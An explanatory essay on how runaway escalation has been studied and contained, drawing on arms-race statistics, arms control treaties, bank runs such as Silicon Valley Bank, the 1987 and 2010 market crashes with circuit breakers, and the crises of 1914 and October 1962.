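The political scientist Michael Wallace gave the most dramatic answer in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He collected 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing just beforehand and multiplied the two rates. If the product was above a certain level, he counted the pair as being in an arms race.

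| | Ended in war | Did not end in war |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race beforehand | 23 | 5 |
| No arms race | 3 | 68 |

Of the disputes with an arms race, 82 percent ended in war, compared with 4 percent of those without one. Wallace claimed only that arms races seemed to make a dispute far more likely to turn into a war, not that they cause wars by themselves.

Critics, including Erich Weede and Paul Diehl, soon found two problems in the coding. Wallace treated each pair of countries as a separate dispute, so the First World War entered the table several times, for example as Germany against France and Germany against Russia. Most of his 26 wars were pieces of the two world wars. A country that arms quickly before a war with five others can therefore count as five confirmations instead of one. Wallace also multiplied the two countries' growth rates, which lets a one-sided buildup count as a race,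 since rates of 20 percent and 1 percent give the same product as 5 percent and 4 percent.

In 1983 Diehl combined the pairs into single disputes and counted an arms race only if both sides had raised spending by at least 8 percent a year for three years. The relationship between arms races and war almost disappeared. Only 3 of 12 disputes with a mutual buildup ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without one.

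Susan Sample compared the two competing measures in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and reached an intermediate conclusion. She found that before 1945, disputes between great powers were more likely to become wars if the powers had been in an arms race. That link disappeared after 1945, perhaps because nuclear weapons made war between them so dangerous.

All of these studies began with disputes, so they could not detect cases where an arms buildup deterred rivals from starting a dispute at all. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) instead began by identifying arms races among rival states since 1816, whether or not a dispute followed. It found that rivals were more likely to have disputes, and more likely to go to war, during an arms race. This is evidence against the idea that a buildup keeps the peace by deterring the other side.

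So Wallace's 82 percent is much too high, but arms races and war were probably associated, at least before nuclear weapons. It is harder to judge how much arms races caused the wars. Governments that expect a war buy weapons for it, so a race can be a symptom of the hostility that later leads to fighting. The land race before 1914 seems to have been both a symptom and a cause, since it grew out of earlier crises and then gave Germany a deadline. The largest arms race in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them.

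### How governments have limited them

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into another battleship race. Britain was deep in debt to the Americans, and Congress did not want to pay for the huge fleet it had authorized in 1916. At Washington in 1922, the three powers agreed with France and Italy to scrap many ships, build no new battleships for ten years, and limit their fleets to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

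The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés can watch. A government that cheated would give its rivals plenty of warning. AI software is far harder to count than battleships. The treaty limited only what was easy to define. It did not cap the number of cruisers under 10,000 tons, and the navies promptly began to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. Japan came to resent its smaller share and left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

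Nuclear arms control also began with things each side could count from a distance. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers, and the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. A companion treaty limited each side to two missile defense sites, so that neither would need more missiles to get through the other's defenses, the reaction McNamara had worried about. Satellite images showed how many silos there were but not how many warheads each missile carried. SALT therefore did not limit warheads, and both sides added thousands of them during the 1970s.

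The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single forbidden missile proves a violation. Soviet leaders also accepted inspectors at bases and at a missile factory, which they had refused to do for decades. By then they were struggling with the cost of the arms race. The CIA history even blames the simultaneous buildup of nuclear and conventional forces for destroying the Soviet economy.

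In each case, exhaustion helped persuade governments to negotiate, and they could trust the deal because they could count what it limited. Neither guaranteed that the deal would last. The INF treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

### Nuclear limits in 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia offered to keep observing the limits, but according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington refused because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. DeCamp (2026) reported in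 *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that they had not begun to negotiate a replacement as of late September.

Both countries can expand quickly, where a battleship race would have taken years, because they have warheads in storage that would fit on existing missiles. In *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state media, Mamrov (2026) quotes a Russian diplomat who said that Washington had confirmed it was ready to use this reserve and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. He was speaking for one side in the dispute, but the reserve does exist.

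China makes the problem harder. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production. The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarized in Business Standard's *Nuclear arms as national power* (2026), also finds that the number of warheads worldwide is rising. Richardson's equations covered two countries, but with three, a ceiling high enough for the United States to match Russia and China together looks like a threat to each of them separately.

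The American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Donald Trump spoke of reducing the number of nuclear weapons on Earth, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Their declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no limits. An analyst interviewed for *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought China had done well to avoid committing to a three-way negotiation that it considers unfair.

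Two days later, in *The 700 Club* (2026), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis proposed that, as a modest first step, each of the three countries pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, so none would have to give anything up, and they could count each other's launchers by satellite, without inspectors. The pledge would have the same weakness as SALT, because it would limit launchers but not warheads. Lewis accepts this because the aim is to allow time for talks before the three governments commit to larger forces, which are hard to cancel once budgeted.

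## Financial panics: runs, forced selling and automated trading

Authorities have stopped many financial panics, sometimes within days, because they had powers over banks and markets that nobody has over sovereign states. Without those powers, panics would probably be harder to stop than arms races, since governments have years to negotiate, while depositors who hear that their bank is in trouble have only hours and most have never met. How well the powers work depends on what drives the panic. People may rush to withdraw money because they expect others to do so, or falling prices may force them to sell regardless of what they expect.

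### A sound bank that cannot pay everyone at once

A bank takes deposits that people can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) argued in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* that this mismatch is both the service a bank provides and the reason it can collapse. People don't know in advance when they will need their money, and a bank pays those who need it early more than they would get by selling a long-term investment in a hurry. In their model, a bank that could never suffer a run would leave its depositors no better off than if they held the investments themselves.

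Suppose that 100 depositors have $1 each in a bank. The bank keeps $20 in cash and has lent out $80. If it waits, the loans will repay $100, but if it has to sell them now, they will fetch only half their face value. The first 20 people to withdraw get the cash. After that, the bank has to sell $2 of loans to raise each $1, and those loans would have repaid $2.50. If *w* people withdraw early, and *w* is at least 20, the bank can repay everyone who waits as long as

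100 − 2.5(*w* − 20) ≥ 100 − *w*,

which holds up to *w* = 33.

| People who withdraw early | Loans sold, at face value | Later repayment on the rest | Owed to those who wait | What each of them gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0 | $100 | $80 | $1, with $20 left over |
| 33 | $26 | $67.50 | $67 | $1 |
| 34 | $28 | $65 | $66 | 98 cents |
| 50 | $60 | $25 | $50 | 50 cents |
| 60 | $80 | $0 | $40 | Nothing |

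At 60 withdrawals, the bank has sold everything and run out of money. A depositor who expects at most 33 people to withdraw can safely leave his dollar where it is, and does better by waiting if the depositors share the surplus. If he expects everyone to withdraw, he should join them. The first 60 in line will get their dollar and the other 40 nothing, so running is worth 60 cents on average and waiting nothing. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* calls this a first-mover advantage, and it exists only because the bank pays in full, in order of arrival, until it runs out.

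The game is a stag hunt with a hundred players and a tipping point at about a third of them. It fits the definition of a runaway process better than anything in 1914 does. No depositor wants the bank to fail, since a run means that loans that would have repaid $100 bring in only $40. But a depositor who holds one dollar of the hundred can't save the bank by leaving that dollar in.

Diamond and Dybvig thought that almost anything everyone noticed could start a run, including a poor earnings report, a run on another bank, or even sunspots. People would still use banks as long as they thought a run was unlikely enough. Their theory explains how a run can destroy a healthy bank, but not why some banks have runs and others don't.

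### How small differences in information decide the outcome

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found a way to answer that question, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied it to Diamond and Dybvig's bank in 2005. They assumed that each depositor has a slightly inaccurate impression of how good the bank's loans are and knows that other people's impressions differ from his.

Suppose nobody in the example needs cash early, depositors share whatever the bank earns, and they are unsure how much the loans will repay. If the loans will repay less than $80, the bank can't return everyone's dollar even if they all wait, so any depositor who is sure of this will withdraw. But nobody has a reason to run if the bank is so strong that buyers would pay full price for its loans.

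A depositor whose information points to $82 knows it could be wrong by several dollars, and that many others have probably seen figures below $80 and will withdraw. So he withdraws too. Someone whose information points to $84 then has to worry about people like him. The fear spreads to depositors with higher and higher figures, in the same way as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of arming.

It stops at the switching point, the figure where a depositor is undecided between withdrawing and staying. Because he can't tell whether his impression is better or worse than other people's, any number of withdrawals from none to 100 seems equally likely to him. Averaging his payoffs over these possibilities puts the switching point at about $167 when the loans sell for half their face value. A bank whose loans would repay $100 would therefore fail, even though it is solvent with $20 to spare. If it could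 sell its loans for 90 percent of their face value, the switching point would fall to about $101.

In this theory, then, runs happen to weaker banks rather than at random. A bank can have a run while still well short of insolvency, and how far short depends on what its assets would fetch in a quick sale. Near the switching point, slightly worse news can move almost everyone from waiting to withdrawing. The result also depends on information staying private. If everyone sees the same announcement and knows that everyone else has seen it, both calm and panic can become possible again.

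### Taking away the reason to run

A bank can defend itself against a run by limiting withdrawals. If the bank in the example announces that it will close its counter after 33 withdrawals, the other 67 depositors know they will get their money later and have no reason to hurry. Diamond and Dybvig showed that when the number of people who really need cash is predictable, the threat to close is enough to prevent a run, and the bank never has to carry it out.

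That number is seldom predictable. If 40 people need money for rent and wages, seven of them will go without. Banks in the United States commonly suspended payments before deposit insurance, and people hated it. Diamond and Dybvig cite Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's suggestion that the newly created Federal Reserve, the American central bank, may have made the runs of the 1930s worse by preventing banks from suspending payments early. The runs ended with a week-long closure of the whole banking system, which was harsher than any earlier suspension.

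Deposit insurance works better in the model because a government can wait to see how many people withdrew and then tax everyone, including those who left with their money. A bank has to pay the person at the counter without knowing how many are behind him, and a private insurer can promise only as much as it has in reserve. If people believe the government's guarantee and the number who need cash is predictable, nobody runs and the government never has to pay.

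A central bank can have a similar effect by acting as a lender of last resort, lending to banks when nobody else will. Suppose it lends the bank in the example $1 for every $1 of loans that the bank pledges, and charges no interest. Each withdrawal after the first 20 then costs the bank $1 of later repayments instead of $2.50. Even if all 100 depositors withdraw, the bank can borrow $80, pay them, collect $100 when the loans fall due and have $20 left after repaying the central bank. There is no longer a tipping point, even though the loans are no better than before.

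In both cases, an authority outside the run changes every depositor's incentives at once. But the bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model holds riskless assets, so the theory is harder to apply when depositors have good reason to think a bank has lost money.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. Its deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the bank put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. In 2022 it removed its protection against rising rates because it expected rates to fall, but they kept rising. By the end of the year its unrealized losses were about $17.7 billion,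 more than its capital of $15.5 billion.

The other weakness was that more than 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured. American deposit insurance normally covers $250,000 per customer at each bank. Companies kept far more than that in their accounts to pay their staff, and the bank's managers believed their customers were loyal.

On Wednesday, 8 March 2023, as part of an attempt to strengthen the bank, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate that uninsured depositors took the news as a sign of distress and looked more closely at the bank's accounts (Barr, 2023, *Bank Oversight*). He said that talk of a run spread on social media, and because many depositors knew one another through the same investors, they "essentially acted together."

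On Thursday they withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits. Another $100 billion in withdrawals was queued for Friday, bringing the total to 86 percent of deposits. SVB could not pay, and California's banking regulator took it over that day.

Losses made SVB vulnerable to a run, but the expectation that others would leave seems to have determined the day and speed of the run. The losses were larger than the bank's capital if it had to sell its assets. Most of them had existed for months, though, and depositors left only after an announcement that they all saw at once. SVB therefore fits neither the pure panic of Diamond and Dybvig nor the older view, which they attribute to the economist Irving Fisher, that people run because a bank's assets no longer cover its debts.

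The run then threatened other banks. According to Senate Banking Committee records, customers withdrew $17.8 billion from Signature Bank, which also failed that weekend. On Sunday, 12 March, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer used an exception for risks to the whole financial system to guarantee every deposit at both banks in full. The Federal Reserve also began lending to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds, which it counted at face value even if their market price had fallen. Like the central bank's loan in the example, this let a bank with enough such bonds meet a run without selling any of them at a loss.

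Despite the guarantee, SVB's shareholders lost their investment and its senior managers lost their jobs. The insurer first estimated that SVB's failure would cost its fund $20 billion and later lowered the figure to $16.1 billion.

### Selling because prices have fallen

Forced selling, unlike a bank run, can spread even when nobody is acting on what they expect others to do. Suppose an investor owns $100 of shares and borrowed $80 to buy them, and his lender requires that his own money make up at least a fifth of their value. If prices drop by 5 percent, he has $95 of shares and only $15 of his own money in them, which is less than 16 percent. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand that he restore the required share. If he has no cash, the 5 percent drop forces him to sell $20 of shares, more than a fifth of his holding, to pay off part of the loan.

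If many investors are in this position, their sales lower the price further and set off more margin calls. This positive feedback dies out only if it is weak enough, as with Schelling's nervous governments and Richardson's arms races. If each 1 percent fall causes sales that lower prices by less than another 1 percent, the decline eventually stops. Otherwise prices keep falling until the forced sellers have nothing left or new buyers appear.

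In the 1980s, large investors adopted a selling rule, called portfolio insurance, that had this effect without any borrowing. When share prices fell, a fund's managers followed a formula to sell shares or index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the market as a whole. When prices rose, they bought them back. Investors wanted to limit their losses more cheaply than by buying options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price. The rule could work for one fund, as long as others were willing to buy what it sold. Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, by a member of the staff that investigated the crash, estimates that investors were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way by October 1987.

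The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), under the banker Nicholas Brady, reconstructed what happened next. In mid-October, a large trade deficit pushed up interest rates, and a proposed tax law lowered the share prices of expected takeover targets. As prices fell, portfolio insurers followed their formulas and sold without regard to price. Other traders could guess how much the insurers still had to sell, so they sold first, which lowered prices further and led to more selling under the formulas.

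On Monday, 19 October, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on its worst day in the crash of 1929. Three portfolio insurers sold nearly $2 billion of shares that day, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion in the futures market. Arbitrageurs, traders who normally keep share and futures prices in line by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, spread the selling from one market to the other. After midday the electronic system they used could no longer keep up. Share and futures prices no longer stayed in line, and both markets were close to free fall. In four trading days, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 percent of them changed hands.

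The Task Force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Fund managers had built a strategy on being able to sell quickly without moving the price much, as a fund could on an ordinary day. But many funds were following the same strategy, so they all needed buyers at once.

Portfolio insurance can't fully explain the crash, because share prices also crashed that month in countries where few investors used it. Individual institutions also had more control over the selling than individual depositors have over a bank run. The Task Force found that surprisingly few institutions did much of it, and a few of them could have eased the pressure by waiting, though that would have meant breaking the rule they had sold to their clients.

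The danger spread beyond share prices when people began to fear that a large investment firm or a clearinghouse, which guarantees trades between buyers and sellers, might fail. Some firms stopped trading with others because of this fear. The Federal Reserve stepped in to make sure credit was available, and no clearinghouse or major investment bank defaulted.

### Thirteen minutes and five seconds

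By 2010, computer programs did much of the trading that people had done in 1987. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length from the official account of 6 May 2010, a joint report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

Investors were already nervous that day. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of future based on the S&P 500 share index, to protect the value of shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price and no time limit.

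High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, were among the first to buy. They rarely hold large positions for long, and they soon began to sell too. With few other buyers left, their programs passed the same contracts back and forth. According to the SEC-CFTC report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds just after 2:45, but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume, and the mutual fund's program sold faster because its sales were tied to volume.

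By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4 percent in 23 minutes.

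Individual shares took longer to recover. Many small investors had left standing orders to sell if a share dropped below a certain price, and the fall triggered those orders when hardly anyone was buying. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

The exchange disputed how much one order could explain. In its reply, which Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints in part, it pointed out that the order was 1.3 percent of the contracts traded that day. But the order's share of the day's volume is a poor measure of its effect during the few minutes when buyers were disappearing. Kirilenko and colleagues agree that a large sell order can cause such a crash when market makers, who make money by always offering to buy and sell, are holding too little in reserve to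 absorb it. They found that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by selling to the last buyers at each price before slower traders could.

Nobody wanted this outcome, including the mutual fund, whose own selling lowered the price it received. The fund could have limited the damage by setting a minimum price in its program. Because the market was tightly coupled, people had little time to find out what was happening once the fall began. Writers on automated weapons have since drawn on the episode for the idea of a "flash war".

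### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause gave buyers time to place orders and stopped the programs from reacting to one another. No news about the economy arrived during it. The safeguard was a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts a process so that people have time to assess it. Brady's Task Force had recommended such rules after the 1987 crash, and exchanges have added more since.

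American share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again if it falls 13 percent, unless it is late in the afternoon. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes the rules for share index futures at night, when the share exchanges are closed. Prices can't move more than 7 percent, but trading can continue within that limit. A move of more than 3.5 percent within an hour pauses trading for two minutes.

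The 2010 Flash Crash is the best evidence for halts, because the fall had so little to do with new information. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, so that traders submit orders together instead of racing to get out first. An official advisory committee also thought the five-second pause had worked well, but its members warned that five seconds might be too short if important news had caused the fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

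The prospect of a halt can also cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. If the market has fallen 6 percent and trading will stop at 7, anyone who may need to sell has a reason to do so now, and those sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Gould (1988) similarly told Congress after the 1987 crash that narrow limits and frequent halts would be self-defeating because they would themselves disrupt the market.

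China tried narrow limits in January 2016. Its exchanges were to stop trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. The index reached both limits on the first day. Three days later it reached both again within half an hour of the opening, and regulators abandoned the rule that night. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, American shares hit their own 7 percent limit on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied those halts, concluded that they had calmed the market, and found no clear magnet effect. Among other differences between the two cases, China's limits were closer together. Only two percentage points separated them, so when trading resumed after the first halt, investors had good reason to expect another soon.

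Trading halts in a share market are less dependable than a bank's suspension of payments. If the bank in the example stops paying after 33 withdrawals, it can promise the other depositors their full dollar later, so they gain nothing by hurrying. An exchange can't promise what a share will be worth when trading resumes. A halt only delays sales, which helps if people are selling out of confusion but does little if they have to sell to repay a loan.

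Halting one market can also push the selling into another. The Task Force therefore wanted coordinated halts across shares, futures and options. Regulators had treated these as separate markets, although traders moved freely between them. In 1914, by contrast, Europe's exchanges had closed one by one.

### The other crisis of July 1914

On 24 July, news of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia set off heavy selling across Europe. NatWest Group's *August 1914* describes how, whenever an exchange closed, investors took their sales to the nearest one still open. Each closure protected brokers in one city but increased selling pressure in the next. London became what *The Economist*, quoted in Jubin (2014), called "a dumping ground for liquidation for the whole Continent of Europe."

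London also had its own problem because its finance houses had guaranteed the debts of merchants all over the world, through short-term promises to pay known as bills of exchange. When international payments broke down, the merchants couldn't send the money, so the finance houses had to find it themselves. Banks held many of these bills and had also lent to stockbrokers, so they were in danger if either the finance houses or the brokers failed. The banks began to call in loans, which forced brokers to sell more shares.

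The London Stock Exchange closed on the morning of Friday, 31 July, for the first time since it was founded in 1801. The closure postponed the settlement of trades that would have ruined many members at the new prices, according to the blog Adam Smith, Esq. (2016), which quotes a history of the crisis. New York's exchange closed later the same day. In *Saving the City*, the historian Roberts describes a long line of people outside the Bank of England waiting to change banknotes for gold coins. The Bank raised its interest rate from 3 to 4 percent on Thursday and to 8 percent on Friday to discourage people from taking money out, according to History Today. *War Finance (Great Britain and Ireland)*, from 1914-1918-online, notes that bankers had been complaining for years that the Bank's gold reserve was too small for a war.

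Then, on Sunday, 2 August, the government used its legal powers to let the finance houses postpone payment on their bills for a month. Monday was a public holiday, and the government kept the banks shut for three more days. It printed a new paper currency in small notes to give people an alternative to gold, and on 6 August it declared a general moratorium, which suspended most debts. When the banks reopened on 7 August, there was no run. A week later the Bank of England began to buy bills that no one else would take, with the government covering any losses. Bank Underground's *The Great War and the Bank of England as Market Maker of Last Resort* (2019), by the Bank's own staff, compares this to the Bank's actions in the 2007–09 crisis. The United States met its own panic with emergency banknotes, which Congress had authorized after a crisis in 1907.

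These measures stopped the collapse, but business took months to return to normal. *War and Lombard Street*, a contemporary account, reprints further proclamations on the moratorium, the last dated 30 September. New York resumed full trading, with restrictions, in December, and London's exchange stayed shut until January 1915.

London closed its stock exchange less than two hours before Berlin proclaimed the state of imminent danger of war. In both the financial and the diplomatic crisis, people feared they would be worse off if others acted before them. But the British government could order every debtor and creditor under its laws to wait at the same time, so no bank was put at a disadvantage by waiting. Nobody could order Austria-Hungary, Russia and Germany to wait. Britain's foreign secretary, Grey, could only propose mediation, and each government had to judge whether the others would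 use the delay to prepare.

The British state could also print more cash if depositors wanted it, and one depositor's banknote didn't make another's less safe. In 1914, by contrast, mobilizing earlier made Russia more secure at the expense of Germany's security. An international body with the power to halt all mobilizations would have removed the fear of mobilizing too late, but it would not have removed Germany's fear that Russia would be stronger by 1917, or stopped a government that wanted the war.

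### What a reliable rescuer costs

Authorities that stop panics can encourage the risks that lead to them. Suppose a bank has $95 of insured deposits and $5 of its owners' money. It can make an investment that is equally likely to gain $15 or lose $15, so on average it earns nothing. If the investment succeeds, the owners have $20. If it fails, they lose their $5, and the insurer pays the other $10. The owners gain $5 on average at the insurer's expense. Uninsured depositors who understood this would demand more interest or leave, but insured ones have no reason to do either.

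Diamond and Dybvig saw that a lender of last resort could create the same problem for a whole industry. If banks expect a rescue whenever many of them fail together, each has a reason to take the same risks as the others. Their example was a bank that borrows short-term and lends long-term, which loses money when interest rates rise. SVB failed forty years later after taking that kind of risk, though its managers seem to have misjudged interest rates rather than counted on a rescue.

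A central bank can try to limit the problem by leaving its intentions vague, but depositors who doubt that it will help may then run, as they did in the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent too little. Diamond and Dybvig preferred deposit insurance because it is a firm commitment, which the government can honor while still punishing the bank's owners and managers. In 2023 the authorities did punish owners and managers, but they also repaid deposits far above the insured limit, so large depositors now have less reason to ask how a bank invests their money.

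The number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's article, according to a critical essay from the libertarian Cato Institute. The economists Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have a banking crisis. Countries that expect trouble may adopt it sooner, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The link was weaker where banking regulation and the legal system were strong, as would be expected if supervisors were limiting the risks that insured depositors ignored.

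## Crises that stopped short, and the features that made the difference

A list of disasters can't show which features caused them, because the same features may be just as common in crises that ended peacefully. Europe went through several such crises before 1914 with much the same alliances and mobilization schedules.

### Europe before 1914

In the decade before the First World War, diplomacy contained four dangerous episodes listed by Gavin: two crises over Morocco, one over Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1908–09, and the Balkan Wars.

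The crisis most like July 1914 began in November 1912. Serbia had just conquered a large piece of Ottoman territory and wanted a port on the Adriatic, which Austria-Hungary refused to allow. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, backed Serbia and at one point talked of settling the matter by force. The Tsar and his war minister favored a partial mobilization that winter, but the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, talked them out of it. By the end of November Sazonov had dropped the demand for a port in exchange for an international guarantee that Albania's ports would be neutral. Serbia kept most of its other gains.

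Two more scares followed in 1913. Montenegro seized Scutari, a town that the great powers had assigned to Albania, and left in May after Austria-Hungary threatened to act alone. Sazonov had decided that Montenegro wasn't worth a war. In October, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to withdraw its troops from the parts of Albania they were occupying, compared with the 48 hours it allowed in the ultimatum of July 1914. Serbia agreed within three days.

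These crises were easier to settle partly because there was something to divide. Serbia could lose a port and still gain a province, but in 1914 Austria-Hungary would either humiliate Serbia or fail to. Russia had also been willing to give way in 1909 and 1912 because its army wasn't ready. By July 1914 the Tsar had dismissed Kokovtsov, and in March the British ambassador had reported that most of the Tsar's advisers wanted a firmer policy. In the winter of 1912–13, Germany had also held Austria-Hungary back and had not mobilized, so the German mobilization timetable never started.

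Alliances and war plans were therefore not enough to produce a general war. But the peaceful endings don't prove that the risk was small. If each of Gavin's four episodes had carried a 20 percent chance of war, Europe would still have had a 41 percent chance of avoiding war in all four. The episodes also weren't independent, because Russians remembered 1909 as a humiliation and each retreat made the next one harder.

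### What Grey learned from success

The London conference of ambassadors, held during the Balkan Wars, first met on 17 December 1912, after the worst danger had passed. Russia had conceded the port about three weeks earlier. The conference made that concession formal and spent months on Albania's borders. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary who chaired it, nevertheless came to believe that it had kept the peace.

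On 9 July 1914 Grey told the German ambassador that he would follow the same policy as in the Balkan crisis. He meant to wait until matters became serious and then call another conference. He thought it could start work at a day's notice, although the earlier conference had taken weeks to arrange. He did not raise the new crisis with the cabinet until 24 July, and his office proposed the conference on 26 July, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

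The proposal asked governments to suspend military operations but not mobilization. When the German ambassador warned that Germany would have to respond if Russia mobilized, Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, replied that the main thing was to prevent active operations. That would have been sensible advice in 1912, when troops had stood on the border for months without fighting, but it was bad advice in 1914 because the German plan was to attack at once.

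Austria-Hungary, however, had concluded from the same events that an ultimatum worked better than a conference. The conference had led to long arguments over Albanian towns, while Serbia had yielded to the ultimatum of October 1913 in three days. In January 1913 the British ambassador in Vienna had already predicted that Austria-Hungary would settle the next Serbian crisis alone, whatever the consequences.

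The historian Annika Mombauer doubts that Grey could have seen how different 1914 was, since Vienna and Berlin kept their plans secret. But by 16 July his ambassador in Vienna had told him that Austria-Hungary would use force unless Serbia submitted at once. Whether an earlier offer would have helped is harder to judge. The historian Paul Schroeder considered Grey's inaction in early July the most important development of the crisis. But if Copeland is right that Germany wanted a continental war, no British offer would have satisfied it.

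### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy, who learned of them on the 16th, had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how the First World War began, and had urged his aides to read it. His brother Robert, the attorney general, recalled him saying that he did not want anyone to write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*. Tuchman exaggerated the power of the timetables, but her book made Kennedy watch for ways events might move faster than his orders, whereas Grey's earlier success had encouraged him to wait.

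Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the missile sites and then invade, and at first he leaned toward an air strike too. But the Air Force couldn't promise to destroy every missile, and bombs would kill Soviet soldiers. After six days of secret discussion he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Unlike a bombing raid, stopping a ship could be reversed, and a blockade would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to think about his reply. The navy let a Soviet tanker through on 25 October and boarded its first ship, a Lebanese freighter, the next day. Kennedy said afterward that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours.

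The delay gave Soviet crews time to keep working on the missiles already in Cuba, so the case for bombing the missiles before they were ready grew stronger each day. The Americans also underestimated the Soviet force on the island. They thought it had about 10,000 troops, but it had about 42,000, along with nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that an invading army might have faced.

On Saturday, 27 October, two U-2 flights led to confrontations that neither leader had ordered. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down one of the planes without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. The other, on a routine air-sampling flight near the North Pole, strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. Khrushchev later pointed out to Kennedy that the Soviet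 Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a bomber.

The third incident took place under the Atlantic. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had been out of contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was nearly unbearable. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled decades later that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov said that another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm Savitsky. Other Soviet submariners have disputed Orlov's account, so it is uncertain how close the captain came to firing. But the blockade, Kennedy's cautious option, had brought the destroyers and the submarine together.

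Kennedy had planned to attack an air defense site if the Soviets shot down a plane, but when they did, he held back. That evening his brother told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey within four or five months, as long as the promise stayed secret. In public, Kennedy offered only a pledge not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev announced the next morning that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, and had the message read on the radio to save time.

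Earlier messages had been much slower. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy, and Dobrynin remembered handing telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install the hotline. They used teleprinters instead of telephones so each side could read a message carefully before answering.

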